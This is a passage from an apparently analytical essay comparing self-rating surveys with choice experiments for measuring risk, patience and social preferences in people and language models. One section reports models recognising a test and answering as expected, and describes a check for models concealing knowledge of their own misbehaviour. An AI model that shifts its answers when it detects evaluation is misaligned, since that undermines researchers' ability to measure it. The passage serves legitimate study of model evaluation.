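Belotti and colleagues list developers' prices for March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most expensive models on the list, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum prompt is about 400 words long, or roughly 550 tokens. A self-rating item needs perhaps 100 tokens, and the answer to either prompt fits in 5. The table shows the resulting cost of 3,000 answers. The last row also includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer.

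| Model | 3,000 self-ratings | 3,000 ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | $0.04 | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.88 | $8.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | $77 | $84 |

A survey item is four or five times cheaper than a game when the model answers without reasoning, but less than 10% cheaper when it reasons first. It never saves more than $7. A game with two players or several rounds costs only a few times more, so the savings are still too small to be a reason to validate a questionnaire.

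Long agent tasks are more expensive. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500. At the prices for Opus 4.6, one run costs $11.25 and a hundred runs cost over $1,100, before any discount for repeated input. Human work is often the larger expense. Someone has to build the environment, and in Project Deal Anthropic also needed 69 employees with things to sell. Blandfort and Pawar say developers might want to ask a model about itself because tasks with many steps, tools and participants are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully.

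Survey items can save money, but to save much they have to predict what a model does over a hundred steps with a budget. One-shot games are already cheap to run, so an item that predicts a model's play in one saves little. The correlations from Bonn are not evidence, even by analogy, that items can predict behaviour over a hundred steps.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model has been trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game and the survey questions, whereas students who had never taken part in an experiment probably didn't know the game. The model may recognise the test and give the answer that seems expected, regardless of how it would behave in ordinary use.

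Direct evidence of recognition comes from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Polachek and colleagues print two examples of this reasoning. The prompt never named the game, but both examples identify it as the ultimatum game and mention that people often reject offers below 20 percent. The second also raises the possibility that "the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given", and then that the user wants the answer from game theory. It describes the situation as hypothetical, although the prompt had promised cash. Both examples end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. Because they were picked as illustrations, and the instructions practically announced an experiment, they can't be used to estimate how often recognition occurs or how far it shifts the offers.

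The format of a question may also reveal its purpose. Wang and colleagues suspect that rating scales and multiple-choice lists lead models to draw on questionnaires in their training text, or to infer what the researcher is looking for. When they replaced an open question with a list of 21 options, answers changed significantly in 55 percent of the model-game combinations they tested. The effect is large, but it could also come from models rounding to the listed options or favouring certain positions in the list.

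A defender of survey items can reply that this objection applies at least as strongly to the games, since the ultimatum game is probably more famous than any single item in the module. If recognition undermines both, it gives no reason to prefer the game. This reply is fair for the hypothetical choices, where researchers can address the problem by changing the scenario. They can turn the lottery into a choice between two suppliers, or the ultimatum game into a dispute over a refund, and see whether the answers stay the same. They can't disguise a self-rating this way, because a question about one's willingness to share has to mention sharing.

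Recognition need not lead to concealment, though. Blandfort and Pawar checked for concealment with a list experiment, a technique for sensitive questions in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true, but not which ones. If the models had known their own rates of bad behaviour and hidden them, the counts should have revealed some of that knowledge. They revealed none, which suggests that the models had little accurate self-knowledge to hide.

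## The case for measuring choices

If models' self-reports reveal little about their dispositions, researchers can ignore them and look only at the models' choices. The economic theory of revealed preference takes this approach. It grew out of Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to study consumers through what they buy at given prices. On this view, a preference is whatever a consistent pattern of choices maximises. A person's account of her tastes is then at best a forecast of her choices, and it is wrong if she chooses differently.

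The definition works only if the choices are consistent. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on two goods. On Monday, A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and she buys 20 of A and 40 of B. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 of A and 20 of B. Each day she spent all 100 points, though the basket she chose on the other day would have cost only 80. No fixed ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

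The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Hal Varian set out testing procedures in 1982 that economists still use, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Afriat also devised an index of how close choices come to satisfying GARP. It is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

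These tests suit language models because they need only many choices, which are cheap to collect, and no right answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that if a model passes, no further test of the same data can show it to be irrational in this sense. But he stresses that the utility function behind consistent choices could be terrible. Consistency shows that there is a utility function to measure, but the researcher still has to find out what it is.

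### Budget choices by GPT-3.5

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to apply GARP to a language model. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The team ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. They also tried two variations with GPT, one stating prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and the other offering 11 ready-made baskets instead of a free choice. The table shows the average consistency scores.

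| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT was more consistent than people in the original version of the test. Random choices would rarely pass, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But when only the presentation changed, GPT's scores fell by more than people's did.

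The team's estimated utility functions raise another doubt, because GPT traded off meat against tomatoes almost exactly as it traded off its own money against a stranger's. Each function has a weight α on the first good and a curvature ρ. For GPT, α was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four domains, and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, α ranged from 0.51 for money today to 0.74 for one's own money, and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98.

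When both parameters are one half, the function is equivalent to √A + √B, and the best plan is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 0.6 units of A or 0.4 units of B, that means putting 60 points on A and 40 on B. A model could do this by copying the ratio in the prompt, whatever the goods were, and would get a perfect consistency score. The estimates don't prove that GPT did this, but they show that a high score could come from a single habit of dividing numbers, in which case the four "preferences" would have no discriminant validity. The prompt also told GPT to act as a human decision maker, so the choices may not be its default ones.

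### Logits as utilities

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, measures risk taking by having a model choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, and requiring it to answer with one letter. When the answer is a single token, the formula that turns the model's logits into probabilities is identical to a standard economic model of choice.

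In a random utility model, each option i has a fixed utility zᵢ plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = zᵢ + T × εᵢ

The shocks εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Option i wins if εⱼ < εᵢ + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T for every rival j. For a given εᵢ, the probability of this is a product with one factor for each rival:

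∏ exp(−exp(−εᵢ) × exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T)), over all j other than i

To average over εᵢ, we multiply by its density, exp(−εᵢ) × exp(−exp(−εᵢ)), and integrate. The second part of the density is exactly the factor that the product lacks for j = i, so we can include all options in a single sum, K = Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T). Substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) leaves a simple integral:

∫ exp(−Kt) dt from 0 to ∞ = 1/K = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

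A language model samples its next token using this formula, with the logits in place of the utilities and the temperature T setting the size of the noise. If A's logit is 1 higher than B's, the model picks B only when B's shock exceeds A's by more than 1 at a temperature of 1, or by more than 2 at a temperature of 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore raised the favoured answer's share from 73 to 88 percent in the earlier example, although the utilities stayed the same.

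Economists who study people see only the choices and must make an assumption about the noise to infer the utilities. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the network's weights, researchers can read the logits directly. This is an advantage, but the identity is not evidence of preferences, because it holds for every token a model produces, including the next word of a weather report. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether the logits behave like the utilities of a consistent chooser before they estimate anything.

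### The portfolio menus

Each portfolio has an expected return μ between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation σ between 10 and 55 percent. The paper assumes that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

This follows from valuing a return of x at x − βx², because the average of x² is σ² + μ². A positive β means risk aversion, and at a β of zero only the expected return matters. A known defect of this approximation is that x − βx² falls once x exceeds 1/(2β). At the highest β in the study, any return above about 44 percent is therefore valued less than a return of 44 percent.

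Suppose a risky portfolio has a mean return (μ) of 10 and a standard deviation (σ) of 30, while a safer one has a mean return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The risky portfolio returns 5 points more, but its σ² + μ² is 875 higher, at 1,000 rather than 125. A chooser prefers the risky portfolio if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057.

To estimate β, the paper relates the model's leaning towards A to the differences between the two portfolios:

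logit of A − logit of B = κ × (μ_A − μ_B) − κβ × (R_A − R_B), where R = σ² + μ²

The scale κ shows how strongly the logits respond to differences in value. A regression yields the coefficients κ and −κβ, and their ratio gives β. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits for 680 menus. For the five closed models, they queried each model 20 times on each of 400 menus and fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers for A, as economists do with human subjects.

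They also showed every menu in both orders, because many models favour the first option. Suppose the logit of A exceeds that of B by 3 when A is the risky portfolio, and by 1 after the portfolios swap places. Half the difference, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, measures the preference for the risky portfolio, and half the sum, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, measures the preference for the letter A or the first position. The model answers A both times, although it leans towards the risky portfolio.

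### Six tests of consistency

The models passed the tests on returns and risks. All twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower standard deviation over its opposite (dominance). When the researchers gradually improved one portfolio from worse than a reference to better, every model's preference switched at some point (continuity). If a model preferred the first of three portfolios to the second and the second to the third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third (transitivity), though a model that answered at random would pass this test half the time. Most models also put nearly all their probability on the permitted letters (completeness), but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter on other tokens.

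The remaining two tests concern presentation. The reflexivity test offers the same portfolio as both options, so an unbiased model should give each letter the same probability. The test for independence of irrelevant alternatives adds a third option that is worse than the original two, which should not change the odds between them. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 on the second test corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

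| Model | Risk aversion β | Transitivity | Identical options | Added third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
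| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The paper's appendix shows that position can affect a model's choice between two different portfolios. This contradicts the main text, which says that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, in which case always choosing the first is harmless. When one portfolio offered more return at more risk, the seven open models chose the same position in both orders 14 percent of the time, so position rather than content determined the choice. The figure was 42 percent when the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the paper's formula, and zero when one was better on both return and risk. Position therefore matters most in close choices, which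 reveal the most about a preference.

The scores for the added third option also need careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B does best, but its logits hardly respond to anything, so an extra option can't change the odds by much. Gemma 4, whose logits respond most strongly to differences in value, does worst.

A model could pass every test in the first group without having anything like a feeling about risk. It would only need to rank portfolios by return divided by standard deviation, a ratio familiar from finance textbooks. On the revealed-preference view this is not a problem, because a preference is just a stable rule for ranking options. But the rule must then stay stable when the same choice is reworded.

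### How risk averse are the models?

Every estimate of β is positive, so all twelve models are risk averse in this task. The highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest. The threshold in the example above is 0.0057, so the four models at the top of the table would prefer the safer portfolio and the other eight would prefer the riskier one.

A single answer can reveal almost nothing about a model's preference, even when that preference is stable. At a temperature of 1, and with each model's estimated values of β and κ, Gemma 4 would choose the risky portfolio in this example about 84 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B would choose the safer one only 53 percent of the time, even though it is one of the most risk-averse models in the study.

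The estimates hardly depend on which menus the researchers use. With randomly drawn menus, β changed by at most 12 percent in the open models. Wording affects the estimates far more, as Buchanan and Foster found when they repeated the experiment with a compact table and with slightly different sentences (for example, "select" in place of "choose").

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact table | β, reworded sentences |
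|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

All the estimates stay positive, so the finding that models are risk averse still holds, but the ranking of the models changes with the wording. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if two wordings put the models in the same order, is 0.14 between the original and the table, 0.57 between the original and the reworded sentences, and −0.04 between the table and the reworded sentences. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation between the original and the table rises to 0.66.

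These figures are rough because they cover only seven models, but they imply that a survey self-rating that agreed perfectly with β under one wording would agree much less well under another. The standard errors do not capture this, because they measure how well the formula fits one version of the prompt. Andrews suggests putting the same problem to a model in several wordings and counting any contradictions as violations. He would hold the model's role fixed, since nobody should expect a model playing a retiree to choose like one playing a trader. By that standard, some of the models are less consistent than their scores on the six tests suggest.

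### Setting a model's risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method recovers a preference they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, one almost risk neutral (0.0001) and one moderately risk averse (0.0045). For each training menu, they calculated the gap between the logits of A and B for a chooser with that β, then adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between that gap and the model's own. On new menus, their estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

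The paper says both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but the standard errors it prints put both outside. The estimates still miss the targets by very little compared with the change from the original model's 0.0091, so the main result stands, and researchers can set a model's risk aversion in this task quite precisely.

Consistency needed separate training. An earlier version of the procedure focused on matching the target preference and lacked most of the penalties for inconsistency. It produced the right β, but when a third option was added, the nearly neutral model scored only 0.36 and the other 0.59. Further penalties for favouring a position or reacting to an inferior option raised these scores to 0.95 and 0.80. A model can have the intended average attitude to risk and still be easily swayed by how the options are presented.

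The experiment is better evidence for the estimator than for the interpretation of β. The training pushed the logits towards the same equation that the researchers then used to estimate β, and the new menus contained the same kind of question. The experiment leaves open whether the trained model would also take more risks elsewhere.

Economists have taken the same approach to social preferences. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) fitted a utility function to models' choices in allocation games, with one parameter for the dislike of having less than others and one for the dislike of having more. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality was higher than is typical of people. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) found that unmodified models cooperated too much in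 economic games and responded too little to payoffs, then fine-tuned models towards explicit utility functions.

### One-letter answers and reasoning

Buchanan and Foster chose models that can answer without reasoning first and limited their answers to a single token. There is good evidence that reasoning first changes a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned. A small Qwen 3 model that reasoned chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by expected value, with little sign of risk aversion. The team call using models that don't reason in economic games "fundamentally ungrounded" because such models often fail basic tests of rationality.

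In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found a similar effect with a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about possible outcomes, increasing whatever made the outcome attractive from one version to the next, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose an improved version less often than a weaker one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 percent of comparisons without reasoning and 59 percent with it. For the smallest model in the family, the share rose from 25 to 58 percent. The standard is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure.

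Buchanan and Foster had four of the models in their study explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimate of β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 8B. All four remained risk averse. This may differ from the result of Tak and colleagues because a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated odds and treat it as the right answer, whereas there is no such answer when a portfolio has both a higher return and a higher standard deviation. Position bias became stronger in all four models, so reasoning doesn't always reduce inconsistency.

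In defence of the one-letter method, Buchanan and Foster say that it measures the default a model brings to a choice before it reasons, which is what matters when a user gives an incomplete instruction and the model answers directly. That is a fair description of some uses but not of an agent that deliberates over an investment. A better reply is that researchers can also measure choices after reasoning. They can let the model reason, record only its final letter and repeat the query many times. The probability of A is then an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might write:

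P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A given r)

The identity between logits and utilities no longer holds for this average, so researchers can't read the utilities directly. They can still fit a random utility model to the answers, as economists do when they study people. The tests of consistency apply as before.

### Described portfolios and real ones

Samuelson's consumers made real purchases, but Buchanan and Foster's models are given two lines about portfolios that don't exist, so their choices are as hypothetical as those in a survey.

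One argument for measuring choices is that they can contradict one another, even when they are hypothetical. If a model rates its willingness to take risks at 6 out of 10, nothing else in the data can refute that answer. A researcher who collects hundreds of choices between portfolios can count how often the choices form cycles, favour inferior options or change with the order of presentation. The same argument favours the quantitative items of the Preference Survey Module over its self-ratings. The module's list of 31 choices between a lottery and a safe amount is a small experiment of this kind, although a single list is too short to test much beyond whether a respondent switches only once.

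In some uses, choosing between described options is the model's real behaviour. When someone asks a chatbot which of two funds to pick, the model receives a description and returns an answer, and the consequences fall on the user. An experiment that poses the same question measures this behaviour directly.

The defence is weaker for choices that can't be summarised in two numbers. In the portfolio task, no model favoured an option that was worse in both return and risk. With the verbal statements used by Ajayi and colleagues, even the better models were often less likely to choose an option after it had been improved. A menu also leaves out the consequences that build up when an agent manages a portfolio over weeks. For such an agent, β is a forecast, as a self-rating is, and researchers would have to check either one against the agent's trades.

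## The case that surveys and games measure different things

A self-rating and a set of choices can both be useful forecasts, but of different things. Someone may call herself cautious because she drives slowly and keeps her savings in the bank, yet choose a lottery over a safe payment in an experiment with a few euros at stake. If both tendencies are stable, neither measure is a faulty version of the other. The evidence for this view comes from research on people. Economists and psychologists who have compared the two kinds of measure in large samples mostly agree that the measures differ, but not on which one captures the preference.

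### The Bonn procedure in five more countries

The fullest comparison is *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026), which adds Colombia and the United States to the team's earlier data from China, Iran and Kenya. The team repeated the Bonn procedure with 1,932 students, 368 to 397 in each country. They used the same games, again held the two sessions a week apart, and adjusted the payments to local prices. They cut the survey to 120 items but kept every item from the Preference Survey Module and the Global Preference Survey. They also added questions to check that students understood the games, and based the main results on students who answered them correctly.

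The table shows how well the module's items predicted play in the paid games. The figures, like those from Bonn, are regression weights on standardised answers. The column for Germany repeats the Bonn figures for the first five preferences. In each cell, the first figure is for the hypothetical game and the second is for the other item. That item is a self-rating, except for positive reciprocity, where it is the choice of a thank-you gift. Negative reciprocity has only one figure because the Global Preference Survey later split its self-rating in two.

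| Preference | Germany | China | Colombia | Iran | Kenya | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.08 |
| Patience | 0.48 / 0.17 | 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.19 / −0.02 | 0.47 / 0.13 |
| Trust | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.08 |
| Altruism | 0.18 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.23 / −0.04 | 0.26 / 0.21 |
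| Positive reciprocity | 0.49 / 0.16 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.11 | 0.24 / −0.02 | 0.52 / 0.10 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Outside Germany, the hypothetical game has the larger weight in 22 of the 25 cells with two figures. The exceptions are patience in Iran, altruism in China and positive reciprocity in Colombia. The two trust items explained 45 percent of the differences in trust play in Bonn, but only 13 to 34 percent in the new countries. That is still more than the roughly 7 percent implied by the correlation of 0.26 in the Bonn pre-test.

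Kosfeld and colleagues also repeated the search for the best pair of items in each country. The best pair almost always included the hypothetical game, but the self-rating varied between countries, and for negative reciprocity it was different in every one. The choice of self-rating hardly mattered, because any of them added little once the hypothetical game was in the pair.

On their own, the self-ratings predicted play to some extent. Across all six countries, their correlations with the matching paid game ranged from 0.15 for negative reciprocity to 0.28 for altruism, so they explained between 2 and 8 percent of the variation between students. Kosfeld and colleagues discuss an earlier validation among low-income households in Kenya, in which only the hypothetical choices predicted paid play. That study had about 100 participants, so the self-ratings might have failed simply because they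 were noisier. But the new sample of Nairobi students was nearly four times as large, and their self-ratings of patience and altruism also added nothing to the predictions from the hypothetical choices.

### Which measures belong together

So far the paid game has served as the standard. Kosfeld and colleagues then treated all the measures alike, using principal component analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the measures that capture as much as possible of the differences between people. The first component is the sum that varies most, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers usually keep a component only if its variance (its eigenvalue) is above 1, which is the variance of a single standardised measure.

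Suppose we have four measures of risk taking: a paid game G, its hypothetical version H, and two self-ratings A and B. G and H correlate at 0.5, A and B also correlate at 0.5, and each game correlates with each self-rating at c. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the two largest components are:

variance of (G + H + A + B)/2 = 1.5 + 2c

variance of (G + H − A − B)/2 = 1.5 − 2c

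The other two components each have a variance of only 0.5. If c is 0.3, the second line gives 0.9, so we keep one component and conclude that all four measures belong together. If c is 0.2, it gives 1.1, so we keep two components. A further step, called rotation, then turns these into one component for the games and another for the self-ratings. Separate components can therefore appear even when all the measures correlate positively with each other, as long as the correlations are much stronger between measures of the same kind.

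The real data look like the second case. For each of the six preferences, the paid game and its hypothetical version fell on the same component, and most of the self-ratings fell on others. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of measure capture distinct dimensions of the same preference. They point out that the components are uncorrelated, but the method guarantees this, so only the grouping is evidence. Altruism is a partial exception to the grouping, because several statements about giving, including the module's own item on willingness to share, fell on the same component as the paid donation.

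The thank-you gift question also poses a hypothetical choice, but it grouped with other questions about gifts and not with the paid investment game. An item apparently has to resemble the game quite closely, not just pose a choice, to group with it.

So the games and their hypothetical versions may agree partly because they share a format. In an analysis of all the preferences together, the measures of risk and patience shared a component, and so did those of trust, altruism and positive reciprocity. Self-ratings almost never grouped across preferences. The games may have revealed something real, such as a general generosity that people don't notice in themselves. But the risk and patience measures both use price lists, and those of trust and positive reciprocity come from the same investment game. Students who tend to switch near the middle of any list, or to send half of any sum, would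 produce the same pattern. The study doesn't separate these explanations. The difference matters for language models because GPT-3.5 could have treated money and tomatoes identically out of a habit like this.

### Differences between countries and between people

A preference measure should also help predict what people do outside the laboratory. Kosfeld and colleagues first compared country averages with published indices. Countries whose students were more patient in the paid game scored higher on long-term orientation, a measure of national culture, and on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Self-rated patience did not follow either index. The trust game matched an index of perceived corruption somewhat better than self-rated trust did. Neither measure showed a clear pattern for risk taking or altruism. These comparisons cover only six countries, so they are suggestive at most.

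Reference bias, the tendency to judge oneself against the people nearby, may explain the games' advantage. A student who is patient by Bogotá's standards and one who is patient by Bonn's may both rate their patience 7, even though one would wait much longer for the same money.

Among individuals, the survey measures did better. The table shows regression coefficients for six kinds of behaviour, using data from the five new countries. The coefficients can be compared within a row but not between rows. An asterisk marks those that differ from zero at the 1 percent level.

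| Behaviour (preference) | Paid game | Hypothetical choice | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (risk taking) | −0.003 | 0.023* | 0.021* |
| Investing in securities (risk taking) | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.057* |
| Saving (patience) | 0.036* | 0.034* | 0.046* |
| Number of close friends (trust) | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.075* |
| Taking part in social organisations (altruism) | 0.012 | 0.032* | 0.035* |
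| Pro-environmental behaviour (altruism) | 0.030 | 0.069* | 0.067* |

Saving is the only behaviour that the paid game predicted. But the researchers relied on the students' own reports of all the behaviours, and as Kosfeld and colleagues noted in the three-country version, the survey items are self-reported too. Someone who likes to appear generous can overstate both her willingness to share and her recycling. The best predictor of saving was agreement with the statement "I try hard to always have some extra money for unexpected expenditures", which is itself nearly a report of saving.

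The hypothetical choices in the middle column don't fit neatly with either the games or the self-ratings. For smoking, social organisations and the environment, they predicted behaviour about as well as the self-ratings did, while the paid games did not predict it. A hypothetical donation costs nothing, so a student can use it to present herself well, just as she can with a self-rating. Hypothetical choices resemble the paid games in predicting play, but sometimes resemble self-ratings in predicting what people say about their lives.

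### Self-ratings in the general population

Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, tested self-ratings on a larger scale. They combined eight datasets with about 13,000 participants, including representative samples of the United States. In one of these, 1,950 adults answered every self-rating twice and made every paid choice twice. The team used the disagreement between the two answers to estimate the noise in each measure and correct the correlations between self-ratings and paid choices, much as the attenuation formula does. For risk, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13.

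The next table compares these adults with the students in Kosfeld and colleagues' study, whose figures are not corrected for noise. The "closest other game" is the one, among the games that measure a different preference, that correlates most strongly with the self-rating, positively or negatively.

| Self-rating | Students: own game | Students: closest other game | US adults: own game | US adults: closest other game |
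|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Patience (impatience for US adults) | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Altruism | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Every self-rating agreed best with its own game among the students, but among the US adults four of the six agreed better with a different game. Self-rated risk taking, for example, correlated more strongly with giving money to a stranger than with choosing a lottery. This is a failure of discriminant validity, though a milder one than it first appears. The impatience item asked about putting off tasks, which has little to do with waiting for money, and it hardly predicted patience in the Bonn data either. The altruism and trust games also correlated almost perfectly with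 each other once the team corrected for noise. No self-rating of trust could therefore agree with one of these games and not the other, so the games lacked discriminant validity too.

More worryingly, Chapman and colleagues found that men rated their willingness to take risks about a third of a standard deviation higher than women did, and that this gap stayed the same after controlling for paid risk choices. Differences by age and cognitive ability also stayed the same. The self-ratings therefore carried some systematic information about people that was not about how they chose between lotteries and safe payments.

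They also show why a self-rating that correlates with the game may still be a poor substitute for it elsewhere. Take three independent quantities u, v and w, each with a variance of 1. Let the self-rating be u + v, the game v + w, and some outcome u − w, so that each has a variance of 2. The self-rating and the game share v, so their correlation is 1/2, higher than any in the table above. The self-rating and the outcome share u, so their correlation is also 1/2. But the game and the outcome share w with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/2. A researcher who used the self-rating in place of the game would get the direction of the game's relationship with the outcome wrong.

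### Thirty-nine measures of risk taking

Psychologists had found a similar gap for risk, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two were self-ratings, and eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from eight behavioural tasks, seven of them paid. The tasks included price lists, lotteries and game-like tasks such as pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst.

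The self-ratings correlated with the behavioural measures at only 0.06 on average. The average correlation was 0.08 among the behavioural measures and 0.20 among the self-ratings. A subsample of 109 people repeated everything six months later, and the average correlation between the two occasions was 0.68 for the self-ratings and 0.46 for the behavioural measures. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between self-ratings and behaviour, because the attenuation formula, with these averages as reliabilities, raises 0.06 only to about 0.11.

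Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor, a single quantity that would explain why many measures overlap, as general intelligence does for mental tests. They found one, and scores on it taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. The factor reflected the self-ratings and the reports of risky activities, but explained almost none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

The averages are not a fair test of any single game, because tasks such as a price list and a virtual balloon require different skills, and some may measure learning or reaction speed as much as risk taking. The lottery tasks shared a factor of their own, although it was less stable over time. The finding is evidence against treating paid behaviour as one instrument, just as the results on hypothetical games are evidence against treating the survey as one.

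### Which measure is the preference?

Chapman and colleagues call paid choices the gold standard. Economic theory defines preferences by choices, and a certainty equivalent translates directly into the curvature of a utility function, while nobody knows how to translate a self-rating of 7 out of 10. On this view, a self-rating that disagrees with paid choices may still reflect something about a person, such as her ideal of herself, but it doesn't measure what economists mean by a preference.

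Frey and colleagues instead conclude that their results suggest "a primacy of self-reports". A trait should be stable and should appear in different measures, and in their data only the self-ratings met both conditions. A fixed but mistaken self-image would also be stable and affect answers to every questionnaire. They answer this objection with research on impulsivity, a neighbouring trait, where descriptions by people who knew the person correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. That is fairly good evidence that self-reports reflect more than a mistaken self-image. It is weaker evidence about risk taking with money, which acquaintances rarely see.

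Kosfeld and colleagues say the available evidence does not show which measure is better. Self-rated altruism predicted pro-environmental behaviour, but the paid donation didn't. If altruism makes people protect the environment, the self-rating is the better measure. If it doesn't, and people who like to look good gave flattering answers about both their altruism and their behaviour, the game is better. Their data fit both explanations. Observed outcomes, such as bank records, would help to decide between them, but none of the three teams based its case on such records.

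Part of the dispute is about what the measure is for. Lotteries are the right measure for predicting choices between lotteries, and Frey and colleagues would not object, since they consider behavioural tasks indispensable for studying how people respond to a particular way of presenting a choice. The main disagreement is over how to predict behaviour that resembles neither a price list nor a questionnaire, for which there is the least evidence.

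### Survey items for models

For people, the evidence supports hypothetical games as substitutes for paid ones much better than it supports self-ratings, so these two kinds of survey item belong in separate categories. Even Chapman and colleagues are hopeful about hypothetical choices, though they want more research.

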